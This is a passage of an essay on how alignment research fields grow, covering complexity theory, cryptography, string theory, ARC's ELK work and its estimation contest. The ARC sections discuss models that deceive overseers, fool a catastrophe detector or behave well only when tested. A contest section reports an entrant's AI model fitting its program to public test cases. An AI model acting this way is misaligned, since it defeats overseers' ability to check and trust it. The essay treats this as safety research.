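It's much more plausible that the small programmes had harder problems. But difficulty overlaps heavily with the four conditions. Deciding what an agent is seems so hard partly because nobody can break the question up or test an answer, so "the problems were too hard" and "the problems weren't separable" may describe the same fact. Several theoretical fields can help tell the two explanations apart, because their central problems are extremely hard but they still offered newcomers smaller problems they could solve.

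### Complexity theory after 1971

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The field's most famous question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, which was unresolved in 1971 and remained so fifty years later.

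Satisfiability, a typical problem in NP, is the problem of deciding whether a set of requirements on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Checking one assignment is easy, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that a fast algorithm for satisfiability could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. Problems in NP with this property are *NP-complete*. Leonid Levin independently introduced the same concept.

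In 1972 Richard Karp proved that 21 well-known problems are NP-complete. His method was *reduction*, a fast way of translating one problem into another so that the answer stays the same. For example, the clique problem asks whether a network contains k points that all have links to one another, like k guests at a party who all know each other. Satisfiability reduces to it as follows:

1. Take three requirements: "x or y", "not x, or z", and "not y, or not z".
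2. Draw one point for each option in each requirement, which makes six points.
3. Link two points if they belong to different requirements and don't contradict each other. Don't link "x" to "not x", for instance.
4. Look for three points that all have links to one another. The points "x", "z" and "not y" do, so making x and z true and y false meets all three requirements.

Conversely, any assignment that meets every requirement makes at least one option in each true. Options that are true together can't contradict each other, so the corresponding points are all linked to one another. A fast algorithm for the clique problem would therefore give a fast one for satisfiability and, by Cook's theorem, for everything in NP.

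Reduction gave the field an almost unlimited supply of problems that people could work on separately. A newcomer could take a problem from scheduling or genetics, find a known NP-complete problem that translates into it, and write up the proof without waiting for anyone else. Reductions also chain together. If satisfiability reduces to the clique problem, and the clique problem reduces to the newcomer's problem, then satisfiability reduces to the newcomer's problem. The next person could therefore start from any problem already proved NP-complete.

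Feedback was decisive, because a reader could check a short reduction in an hour, and a single case in which the two problems had different answers would refute it. People far outside the field could see why the results mattered, since many were already trying to solve these problems. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a series on the blog Computational Complexity, credits Cook with interesting logicians in the P versus NP question, and Karp with making it important to everyone else. David Johnson's *A brief history of NP-completeness, 1954–2012* (2012) similarly credits Karp with first showing how widely the idea applied. Mentorship was less of an obstacle than in agent foundations because universities already had computer scientists who could supervise this work. By 1979 Johnson and Michael Garey had also written a textbook with a long catalogue of NP-complete problems.

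By 1997, about 6,000 papers a year mentioned "NP-complete" in their title, abstract or keywords, more than mentioned "neural network" or "operating system", according to Christos Papadimitriou's *NP-completeness* (1997). That is a remarkable spread for a theoretical idea, but the count overstates the size of complexity theory, because an engineer who proves that a scheduling problem is NP-complete may never prove another such result.

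In the 1950s, the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and John Nash both wrote letters that foreshadowed the theory. Johnson recounts that the United States kept Nash's letters to the National Security Agency classified until 2012. The field started only with the published papers of 1971 and 1972, though these also contained much more than the letters.

Agent foundations has no equivalent of reduction, a standard procedure for turning a solution to one problem into a solution to another.

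### Cryptography and agreed definitions

For centuries, people judged a code by whether anyone had broken it. Claude Shannon gave a mathematical definition of perfect secrecy in the 1940s, but it requires a secret key at least as long as the message, which is usually impractical. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography in 1976. It lets anyone encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a private key can read it.

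Researchers still needed to define what it meant for such a system to be secure. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed definitions that cryptographers now usually explain as a game. An attacker chooses two messages of equal length. Someone else picks one at random, encrypts it and returns the result, and the attacker guesses which message it was. The attacker's advantage is

|P(correct guess) − 1/2|.

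The system is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key's length as the key gets longer.

This definition rules out some systems that look safe. The simplest form of RSA, a public-key system, encrypts a number m by raising it to a fixed power and keeping the remainder after dividing by another fixed number. A toy version might keep the remainder of m³ after division by 33. Suppose the attacker chooses the messages 2 and 5 and receives 26. Because the key is public, the attacker can encrypt both messages and find that 2 gives 8 and 5 gives 26. The attacker wins every time, and a longer key doesn't help. To satisfy the definition, a public-key system has to add randomness, so that the same message encrypts differently each time.

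Proofs of security also use reduction. Goldwasser and Micali showed that anyone who could win the game against their system could also solve a problem in arithmetic that mathematicians believe is hard. Other researchers could then try to weaken the assumption, speed up the system or find a flaw in the proof, and each could be a self-contained paper.

The cryptographic game closely resembles ARC's contest between a builder and a breaker, and cryptographers also require security against the worst possible opponent. But their rules fix what the attacker can do and what counts as winning, so nobody has to argue about whether an attack describes a possible world. Cryptography also allows partial progress, such as a system that is secure against someone who only listens but not against someone who can trick the recipient into decrypting other messages, or one whose security depends on a particular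 problem being hard. So a worst-case standard doesn't by itself stop a field from growing. Besides having that standard, the original version of ELK lacked agreed rules and intermediate results that researchers could build on.

Cryptographers also had the advantage that practical attacks sometimes tested their definitions. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to decrypt messages protected by a widely used form of RSA by sending altered messages to a server and noting which ones it rejected as badly formatted. Theorists had already defined security against attackers who can learn from a recipient's responses, and his attack showed that this stronger definition mattered in practice. Banks and internet companies also needed people who understood cryptography. So although cryptography grew through definitions and proofs, it doesn't show that a field can grow this way without practical tests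 or outside demand.

Public-key cryptography provides an unusually close comparison between secret and public research. In the early 1970s James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson discovered its main ideas at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept them secret until 1997. Cocks found essentially the same system as RSA several years before its public inventors, yet the academic field grew entirely from the later, published work. This supports Demski's worry about secrecy more strongly than MIRI's own history does, though GCHQ did not want to start an academic field.

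### String theory before and after 1984

In string theory, the basic constituents of matter are vibrating strings. In most versions, these are around 10⁻³⁵ metres long, about 10¹⁵ times smaller than anything the largest particle accelerator can resolve. No experiment has confirmed the theory, and it's hard to say which feasible experiment could refute it. Yet it became one of the largest areas of theoretical physics.

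String theory was once a small field. After a burst of interest around 1970, most physicists left it for a rival theory of the forces inside the atomic nucleus. John Schwarz was one of the few who continued, working at Caltech without a professorship. The turning point came in 1984, when he and Michael Green resolved a problem that seemed likely to make the relevant versions of the theory inconsistent. Quantum theories can contain *anomalies*, terms that make the predicted probabilities meaningless unless they cancel out. In this case, they could cancel only if the theory contained exactly 496 force-carrying fields. A symmetry called SO(32) supplies 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 of them, and Green and Schwarz showed that the remaining terms cancelled as well.

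Physicists could check that calculation without an accelerator. Edward Witten, already one of the most respected theorists in physics, took up the subject, and many others followed. The field now had a striking result and a framework that other physicists could use for calculations, though the basic idea was the same and experiments were still lacking.

A later result checked string theory in a different way. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole's entropy, a measure of how many internal arrangements it could have, is proportional to its surface area. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the arrangements for certain idealised black holes and got the same answer. Because the two calculations were very different and could have disagreed, the match is fairly good evidence that string theory is consistent with other physics,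 though it doesn't show that the world contains strings.

String theory also grew within an existing profession. The people who hired theoretical physicists could evaluate work in string theory because they were used to judging difficult mathematics. Particle theorists could move into the field without retraining from scratch, and existing professors could supervise students. A two-volume textbook by Green, Schwarz and Witten appeared in 1987.

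Critics regard string theory's size as a warning. In 2006 Lee Smolin and Peter Woit each published a book arguing that physicists had put too much into a theory that made no testable predictions. Whether or not they were right, string theory shows that a field can grow for decades without anyone finding out whether its theory describes the world. Agent foundations could in principle grow the same way without making AI safer.

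### Which conditions look necessary

The four conditions compare as follows across the six cases. The historical fields are judged on the period when they grew.

| Field | Feedback | Separable problems | Legibility | Mentorship capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Fast experiments | Many | Low at first, then high | Low at first, then high |
| Agent foundations | Decisive for proofs, weak for definitions | Few | Low, with exceptions | Very low |
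| ELK, worst case | Fast, but open to dispute | Easy to start, no partial credit | Low | Very low |
| Complexity theory | Proofs | Many, through reduction | High | Available in existing departments |
| Cryptography | Proofs and attacks | Many, once definitions existed | High | Available in existing departments |
| String theory | Calculations, almost no experiments | Many after 1984 | High among physicists | Available in existing departments |

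Separable problems are the factor most likely to have been necessary for growth. All four fields that grew had plenty of them, while agent foundations and eliciting latent knowledge both lacked them in some important way. They were clearly not sufficient, since interpretability had them for years while it was still tiny.

A field also seems to need decisive feedback, though apparently not experiments, since complexity theory and string theory relied on proofs and calculations instead. How fast the feedback arrives seems to matter less than whether it is decisive, because ARC's game was faster than most mathematics and still left people disagreeing. Agent foundations has proofs too, but it lacks agreement about the definitions they use. Shared definitions may well be the more fundamental condition in theoretical fields, since they make both feedback decisive and problems separable.

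A field does not have to be legible to machine learning academia in particular. Each historical field was legible to some established profession with jobs to offer, and interpretability at first relied on a few companies whose leaders already believed in it. A field probably needs either such a profession or such employers, because researchers have to earn a living.

A field can also manage without many mentors of its own, at least early on. The theoretical fields borrowed supervisors from neighbouring subjects. Interpretability started with few mentors and produced more as it grew, so its present mentorship capacity is partly a result of growth. But borrowing works only if the supervisors can tell whether a student's work is good, which again depends on shared definitions.

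### How far six cases can support a causal claim

Six cases can refute a claim that some condition is necessary, because one field that grew without it is enough. String theory grew without experiments, so experiments aren't necessary for a field to grow. But six cases are too few to establish that a condition is necessary, or to measure how much it contributes. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Including money, timing and company demand multiplies the number of combinations.

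The historical fields are also a biased sample, because people remember them for having grown. Suppose a condition has no effect on growth but is present in 80% of all research fields. The chance that four successful fields chosen at random would all have it is 41% (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If only half of all fields have it, the chance falls to about 6%. Nobody seems to know the real share, because estimating it would require a list of theoretical fields that stayed small, and historians have had little reason to write about most of them. A field that died out despite having agreed definitions and hundreds of separable problems would be especially informative.

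The cases are also not independent. Cryptographers took the method of reduction from complexity theory, and agent foundations and ELK drew on the same small community. The entries in the table are judgements too, and anyone who fills it in already knows which fields grew. They could easily find separable problems in a successful field that nobody saw as separable at the time.

Changes within a single field are better evidence because more of the background stays the same. String theory expanded after a decisive calculation, although there were no new experiments and some of the researchers were the same. Work on NP-completeness spread after Karp showed that one method applied to many familiar problems. ELK attracted more experimental work once researchers accepted partial success, although usable language models arrived at about the same time. In these cases, growth came soon after outsiders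 gained problems they could solve and check themselves.

Separable problems and decisive feedback probably caused a good part of the gap, though the evidence doesn't justify dividing it into percentages. Demand from companies and the arrival of language models probably explain much of interpretability's growth, and MIRI's choices partly explain why agent foundations shrank. None of these explains why ELK, which ARC made public from the beginning, grew mainly in the versions that researchers could test.

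## How the Alignment Research Center rebuilt its agenda around a measurable goal

ARC eventually made its own research testable too. In 2021 it posed a problem for which partial solutions didn't count, and in 2025 it adopted a goal towards which anyone with a computer can measure progress. The organisation and its motive stayed largely the same, so this change is the closest thing to an experiment in giving conceptual work the conditions it lacked. But there is no control group, and AI tools improved a lot over those years.

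### What the ELK prize achieved

ARC had first tried to attract outsiders with the ELK prize of early 2022, which reportedly paid out about $274,000. The prize drew 197 proposals, a strong response to a problem only a few weeks old. This suggests that many people will try conceptual work if someone states the problem clearly and pays for good attempts.

But entrants depended on ARC's researchers to judge their proposals, so the verdicts stopped when the contest ended. Nobody seems to have published what the entrants did afterwards. Some may have entered alignment research by other routes, but there is no sign that they formed a lasting community around the worst-case problem. In the growth model, the prize raised s for a couple of months and probably had little effect on b. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) describes ARC's earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less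 central to our agenda".

### Why ARC chose to compete with sampling

ARC explained its new goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025), which starts from a simple plan for making an AI model safe:

1. Build a catastrophe detector, for example from several copies of GPT-5 that investigate each of the model's outputs and label it catastrophic or not.
2. Search for the kinds of input most likely to make the model produce a catastrophic output.
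3. Train the model to make those outputs less likely, and keep searching.

The plan has two serious weaknesses. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, and catastrophes may be too rare to measure. If a model fails once in a trillion inputs, its developers could run a billion tests and see nothing wrong. ARC's new goal, which addresses the rarity problem, is to estimate a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computing. When the output is the detector's label, 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophe.

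ARC gives an example of how this could work. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Someone who only watches the final label needs about 10¹⁸ samples to expect a single catastrophe, which would take about 32 years at a billion samples a second. Someone who knows the structure can test each condition separately on a million samples and multiply the three results, so about 3 million samples are enough. (That is a bare minimum, since each condition would turn up only about once. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 300 million samples in total, which is still over a billion times fewer.)

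This saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If the model made them always occur together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. The accuracy of such an estimator therefore depends on the quality of the explanation of the network it uses.

ARC expects an algorithm, not a person, to use these explanations to compute the estimate, so an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. This avoids Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that no explanation short enough for a person to understand could capture a huge network. It also distinguishes ARC's work from most mechanistic interpretability, which aims to give people a partial understanding of the network.

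### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that knowledge of a network's structure can always replace sampling without loss of accuracy. To state this, let M_θ be a network with weights θ that takes a context c, which specifies a question, and a random input x. An estimator G takes the weights, an explanation π, the context and a tolerance ε, and estimates the network's average output over all x.

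The matching sampling principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of the weights has an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ) / ε²).
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

Sampling achieves the time and error bounds by running the network 1/ε² times, which is 10,000 runs if ε = 0.01. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its variance is 0.25 and the expected squared error is 0.000025, so the estimate is typically off by about 0.005.

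ARC includes the context to prevent cheating. An explanation written for a single question could contain the answer, so ARC requires one explanation to work for questions chosen at random.

ARC requires its estimator only to match sampling because some of what a network does may have no explanation. Suppose a circuit has 100 yes-or-no inputs. A rough calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that takes about 10,000 samples to detect. Only the first 10 inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant, but there is no deeper reason for the 49%. Knowing which inputs matter, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the computation that sampling needs. If it has time for only 512, it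 does just slightly better than sampling.

Trained networks should contain much more structure than this. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on them, but the principle doesn't guarantee it. The principle is also only a claim that a good explanation exists. In ARC's stronger version, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, in time proportional to the training time. If explaining took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

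### Why "mechanistic" has no definition

Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator must put it at 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, unless it has an explanation that connects those 100 inputs to the rest.

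This makes sense for a model that behaves well whenever it might be under test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network. ARC doesn't want an estimate of safety to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post on ARC's website by one of its researchers, extends this rule to every component of the network and to anything computed from it. The post adds that an estimator may still use random numbers to choose which parts to examine more closely.

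ARC has guidelines for what counts as "mechanistic" but acknowledges that it has no formal definition. The definition matters because ordinary sampling already meets the time and error bounds on average, so the principle would be trivially true without the word "mechanistic". Nobody can prove or refute the principle as a whole until ARC defines the word. But people can test whether a particular estimator beats sampling on a particular kind of network, and ARC built its new agenda around such tests.

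### Results on random networks

ARC began with untrained networks, whose weights are random. It reasons that trained networks contain the same randomness with structure added, so researchers should learn to handle the randomness first. Most of the work concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

ARC's main method for these networks is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are summary statistics of random quantities. They include averages, variances, covariances and higher-order measures such as how lopsided a distribution is. The method works forwards from the inputs:

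1. Start with inputs drawn from a standard bell curve, so all their cumulants are known.
2. Compute the cumulants of the weighted sums that enter the first layer. In a network with 256 neurons per layer and weights of variance 2/256, each sum has an average of 0 and a variance of about 2.
3. Work out what the neurons do to those sums. Each neuron replaces negative values with zero, which turns a bell curve with standard deviation σ into a quantity with average σ/√(2π), or about 0.56 here.
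4. Use the results to estimate the cumulants of the next layer, and continue to the output.

The formula is exact for the first layer. Its output activations are lopsided and correlated, so later layers need approximations. Tracking more cumulants improves these approximations up to a point. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, including Christiano, reported that cumulant propagation beat sampling on wide networks but broke down as the number of layers grew.

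ARC also reported a method that performs as well as sampling at estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the correct side of many random planes, and extended it to random logic formulas. ARC has made much less progress on trained networks. In 2025 it had a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. It has also released AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, which makes them convenient for testing whether anyone can explain a trained network completely.

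### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, ARC turned the problem for random networks into a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants write a program that receives a network's weights and predicts the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. The program has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations, so faster hardware gives no advantage. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, and lower is better. The multiplier has a minimum value so that a poor estimate can't win by using very little computation. Any method is allowed, including sampling.

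| Round | Network | Operations per network | New prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 8 layers of 256 neurons | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1 | 32 layers of 256 neurons | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 16 layers of 1,024 neurons | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

Each round's compute budget allows about 65,000 runs of the network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the reference answers took roughly 15,000 times as much computing, which implies about a billion runs. In both phases, four-fifths of the main prize money goes to the best scores, and ARC awards the rest for the best algorithmic contribution.

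The leading programs in the warm-up were variants of ARC's own method with small learned networks added. When Phase 1 made the network four times deeper, sampling took over. The fullest public account is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's summary of other entrants' write-ups, produced with help from language models. It gives these scores:

| Method in Phase 1 | Score |
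|---|---|
| Formulas that track only averages and covariances, at best | About 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| One of the best entries with a published method | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| First place on the public leaderboard, method unpublished | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

The best published entries ran the network on 66,048 directions, chosen to cover a sphere far more evenly than random ones would. They also saved computation by identifying neurons that are nearly always off. Several therefore used the weights extensively, although their basic method was still sampling. One leading entry corrected its sampled result with a formula for the first nine layers, which cut the error by about 18%.

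Depth was the main problem for formulas. An earlier version of *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that tracking third-order cumulants reduced the error 46-fold in a 4-layer network but only 1.3-fold in a 32-layer one. Another entrant estimated how good formulas could become by supplying the true averages and covariances at every layer, which gave a score of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. Adding the true skewness and kurtosis of each neuron lowered it to 8 × 10⁻⁹, better than the best score that survived the final check. Formulas could in principle have won Phase 1, but nobody found a way to compute those quantities accurately enough within the budget.

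The census covers only what entrants chose to publish. One entrant looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 scored better than his, and almost none of those were documented.

### Gaming and AI assistance

People can also game a measurable goal. The organisers removed the two best scores in Phase 1, which were far beyond anything a published method could explain. One participant found that the software undercounted a certain operation, which nearly doubled the budget. He reported this and declared his own best score invalid. In the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, another participant pointed to a submission that used exactly the same amount of computing on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that someone had tuned it to the public networks. ARC and AIcrowd will therefore decide the prizes on new networks, and in Phase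 2 they have banned all calculation outside the official counting software.

The organisers encourage entrants to use language models but require disclosure. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd of 311 entrants, reports that AI agents ran most of the experiments in nearly all of the final write-ups. One entrant wrote an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor. Another became suspicious when his score improved too fast, and found that the model he was using had fitted its program to the public test cases.

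According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), Phase 2 submissions close on 17 October. In early October, the organisers had not yet announced the final Phase 1 results. They chose wider and shallower networks for Phase 2 to make cumulant methods more competitive. That is reasonable for a research group that wants to develop those methods, but it means that a Phase 2 win for cumulant methods would be weaker evidence that they are best in general. ARC said at a public meeting that these methods would probably win in the long run, according to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026). If sampling wins again, ARC's expectation that the best algorithms for this problem avoid sampling will look considerably less plausible.

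### How much of the missing structure ARC added

Feedback improved the most. ARC had to judge each ELK proposal, whereas contest entrants can test an idea on a laptop and submit it for an official score. In Phase 1, each team could submit up to 50 times a day. The scores show which program did better, though people can still disagree about whether the contest matters for safety.

ARC can also now divide its research into separate problems. The *Mike's-Eye View* calls the search for new estimators "extremely parallelizable". ARC could ask one academic to extend the work to transformers while another studies a system from physics. During the contest, one participant proved that the set of 66,048 directions is within about 0.02% of the best possible for a broad class of sampling rules, and another proved why such sets work so well. Unlike a failed ELK proposal, these theorems count as progress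 even if ARC's wider plan fails.

The contest also makes the work easier for outsiders to understand. A machine learning researcher who has never heard of ELK can understand a leaderboard rank, and the organisers plan a workshop at NeurIPS in December 2026. But ARC awards the contribution prize at its own discretion. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour "mechanistic" ideas over sampling and careful tuning. ARC has not defined "mechanistic", so entrants who want that prize still have to work out what it means by the term.

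The effect on mentorship is harder to judge. ARC spends little time on most entrants, who have taught each other instead. One entrant published a dataset of 500,000 networks that others used, about twenty published their findings, and at least one built a strong program largely from other teams' published parts. Shared work like this can make it easier for the next researcher to join. But an entrant can also do well by directing AI agents without learning much. One who left almost all of the research to language models tried to learn the subject from them and gave up.

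The contest drew 311 entrants, a large number for a group with about four staff in 2025. But the organisers offered $150,000 in prizes, and the 2022 prize gives reason to expect that many entrants may leave once the money is gone. Even if they do, newcomers will this time have software, test data and proofs they can use without asking ARC. The best evidence of growth would be people still publishing better estimators in 2027 without a prize.

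### What ARC has put off

The *Mike's-Eye View* lists what ARC needs for its full plan. Its author speaks only for himself and is frank about how much is missing.

| Ingredient | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators that match or beat sampling | Working for random MLPs, with other architectures to follow |
| A way to find structure during training and turn it into an explanation | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
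| A way to handle real-world inputs | Little concrete work so far, but the technical questions are clearer |
| A definition of the behaviour to aim for | The most neglected part |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether an output looks good for the right reasons (optional) | On the back burner |

The contest tests only the estimators. Its networks are untrained, so they contain no learned structure to find. This is a large omission because cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Studying a finished network's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way. ARC therefore plans to record structure as training creates it, but it doesn't yet know what form the record should take. The author writes that good simple examples would be "a huge win" and continued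 failure "a huge red flag".

Researchers tend to work on what they can score, and ARC has now made one part of its plan much easier to score than the others. Starting there may still be right, because finding structure helps little without an estimator to apply it. The risk is that researchers will spend several years on random networks, as part of the interpretability field did on sparse autoencoders, before anyone learns whether the later steps are possible.

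### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's reply

Matolcsi's main technical objection was that a network's weights can't explain some facts. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of how people write, and no analysis of the weights will find a deeper reason. An explanation must therefore take some facts as given. But if it can take that one as given, it might also do so with "the model always behaves nicely when we ask it to", and could then leave out a model's plan to deceive people.

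In 2025 one of ARC's researchers conceded that no realistic application could avoid this problem. In 2026 the researcher who had returned to ARC replied by proposing a much sharper line between what must be explained and what can be assumed. ARC now aims to explain everything a network computes, and will accept facts without explanation only when they concern the data the network receives from outside. It will also prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but the claim that the model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself.

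Matolcsi also asked how to decide what to include in an explanation of limited size. Training makes a network store what helps it perform, but a plan to deceive people may not improve its performance, so an explanation built in a similar way might leave the plan out. According to the reply, ARC no longer needs to choose between phenomena inside the network. A network with a trillion parameters would get a single explanation of roughly the same size, built during training to cover all its learned structure. The estimator would handle unimportant, patternless details by running for longer. ARC would still have to choose which facts about the outside world to include.

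ARC accepts another of his objections. If the AI guarding the diamond builds a second AI or hires people to help, an explanation of the first AI doesn't show whether its helpers will use legitimate means. ARC promises no solution beyond giving AI researchers the same alignment techniques it gives human researchers.

These answers describe what ARC hopes to build, so they don't refute Matolcsi's doubts, but some can be tested. For example, the reply predicts that ARC's methods should be able to estimate, more accurately than playing a set of games would, how much less often a chess-playing network wins after losing its queen. Chess has fixed rules and needs no facts about the outside world, so ARC could not blame messy data for a failure there. In 2025 the two sides had only intuitions about whether this prediction would hold.

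### Whether a high score would lead back to ELK

If ARC succeeded completely, it could estimate the average output of any trained network on realistic inputs, and developers could use its estimator on the AI that guards the diamond. If the catastrophe detector reliably flagged thefts that happen once in a trillion plans, ARC's method would make a major contribution to safety by measuring a danger that no feasible number of tests could find.

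The estimator would not solve the case that ELK is about, in which a sophisticated plan leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal. The detector can be fooled in the same way as the people who watched the video, so it would classify the fake as a diamond and raise no alarm. The estimator would then give the correct average for how often the detector raises an alarm, which is almost never, but not for how often a catastrophe occurs.

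ARC returns to ELK through mechanistic anomaly detection. On ordinary plans, the video shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If researchers had an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases, they could check whether it also covers a new plan. With a perfect fake, the forecast would look the same but have a different cause, and a system that detected the difference could warn people without understanding how the video was faked. This method would use the AI's internal computation as well as its behaviour, which is one way around Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem.

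Nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise conjecture. The *Mike's-Eye View* can't begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone at ARC can spell it out, though many people there remain optimistic. A better estimator could help, because ARC needs good explanations of normal behaviour before it can recognise abnormal behaviour. But a team could win every round of the contest without making this idea any clearer.

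ARC has therefore made a small part of its research far easier to join, but it still relies on a few people's judgement to connect that part to ELK. The same author says that choosing goals for ARC's tools requires a strong grasp of its methods and a decent knowledge of alignment, and that few people have both. The contest can teach entrants about the methods, but its scoring gives them no reason to learn about alignment.

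## Which conditions can be built for agent foundations

Agent foundations has nothing like ARC's leaderboard. Since 2024 its supporters have mostly set up conferences, courses and small research groups. Mathematical work on alignment more broadly has recently attracted much larger grants.

### New institutions since 2024

The busiest organiser is Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in AI alignment. About 120 people came to its first conference, in Berkeley in August 2024, according to Iliad (2025). Iliad announced a planned attendance of 150 to 200 for the third, in August 2026. These conferences cover many mathematical approaches to alignment. Iliad planned for about 35 people at a five-day meeting on agent foundations alone, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. That is over four times the eight staff on the 2025 list, which suggests that the list left out a fair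 number of academics and independent researchers, though some attendees were probably visitors from nearby fields.

Iliad's organisers also think academic journals are a poor fit for conceptual alignment research, so they started their own proceedings. The first issue contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months. Authors each had to review two other submissions, assigned at random and often on subjects they knew little about. For the second issue, Iliad planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and double that for an exceptional one. At two reviews each, 25 submissions would cost roughly $10,000, which is cheap for a field that lacks qualified reviewers. *An Alignment Journal* describes plans for a permanent journal with paid reviewers. These reviewers could judge whether a definition matters, but university hiring committees may not have heard of the journal, so at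 first it would help students' research more than their careers.

Iliad runs a four-week course for newcomers, similar to ARENA but with more mathematics and less coding. About 15 researchers wrote the materials, and the April 2026 course accepted 16 of 40 applicants, according to Iliad. Students receive $5,000 for travel and housing. Iliad planned six such courses for 2026, one of them shortened to three weeks. If each took 16 people, 96 would complete the course in a year. The course covers technical alignment broadly, but if one student in twenty went on to agent foundations, the field would gain about five people a year, and it now has eight listed staff.

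Those five would then need mentors. Iliad offers a three-month research fellowship with $6,000 a month for travel and housing (Iliad's autumn programme). It added three more rounds on the grounds that advanced AI may arrive soon (Iliad, 2026). It is too early to know how many fellows will become independent researchers.

Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, has a longer record. In the winter of 2024–25 it ran a fellowship on a $60,000 grant, with 14 applicants and four fellows. According to Dovetail's report on the first three months, wages came to about $24,000 for roughly 1,000 hours of work. The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair found that it took about three months just to bring people up to speed. He noted that a newcomer to an experimental project can train a small model, run an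 experiment and write it up in that time. He also said he couldn't keep up with four people's technical projects, even when he had assigned them himself.

The fellowship continued for several more months, and Altair co-wrote a paper on world models that appeared in 2026. By then Dovetail had a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. Dovetail (2025) advertised ten-week fellowships that could become year-long full-time posts, in a group of roughly four to six. In April 2026 the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) sent its members a similar advertisement seeking strong mathematicians, regardless of their experience in AI safety. This is a modest sign that the field can now recruit outside its original circle.

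CORAL, which develops a mathematical theory of learning agents, has found it harder to grow. Kosoy reported in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that CORAL's two researchers had spent about $400,000 in a year. The money came from five sources, including ARIA and MIRI. Her public appeal for money to hire and train a third researcher raised nothing.

Much larger sums have gone to alignment theory in general. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million fund for outside research. In 2026 some of that team and Timaeus, a research group discussed below, founded a non-profit called Resolution. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, then promised it $108 million, plus $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The $108 million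 is two and a half times what MIRI spent in the ten years to 2023. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Little of this may reach agent foundations, which Resolution lists as one topic among more than a dozen. Its leaders say they want a "critical mass" of researchers, by which they mean enough good people working closely together, not a field that recruits for itself. They plan to hire experienced researchers and do not currently plan to train beginners. In the growth model, well-paid jobs reduce departures (d). But if the people Resolution hires would otherwise have supervised students, the recruitment rate (b) could fall too. Resolution acknowledges this risk and hopes other organisations will do the training.

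### Singular learning theory at Timaeus

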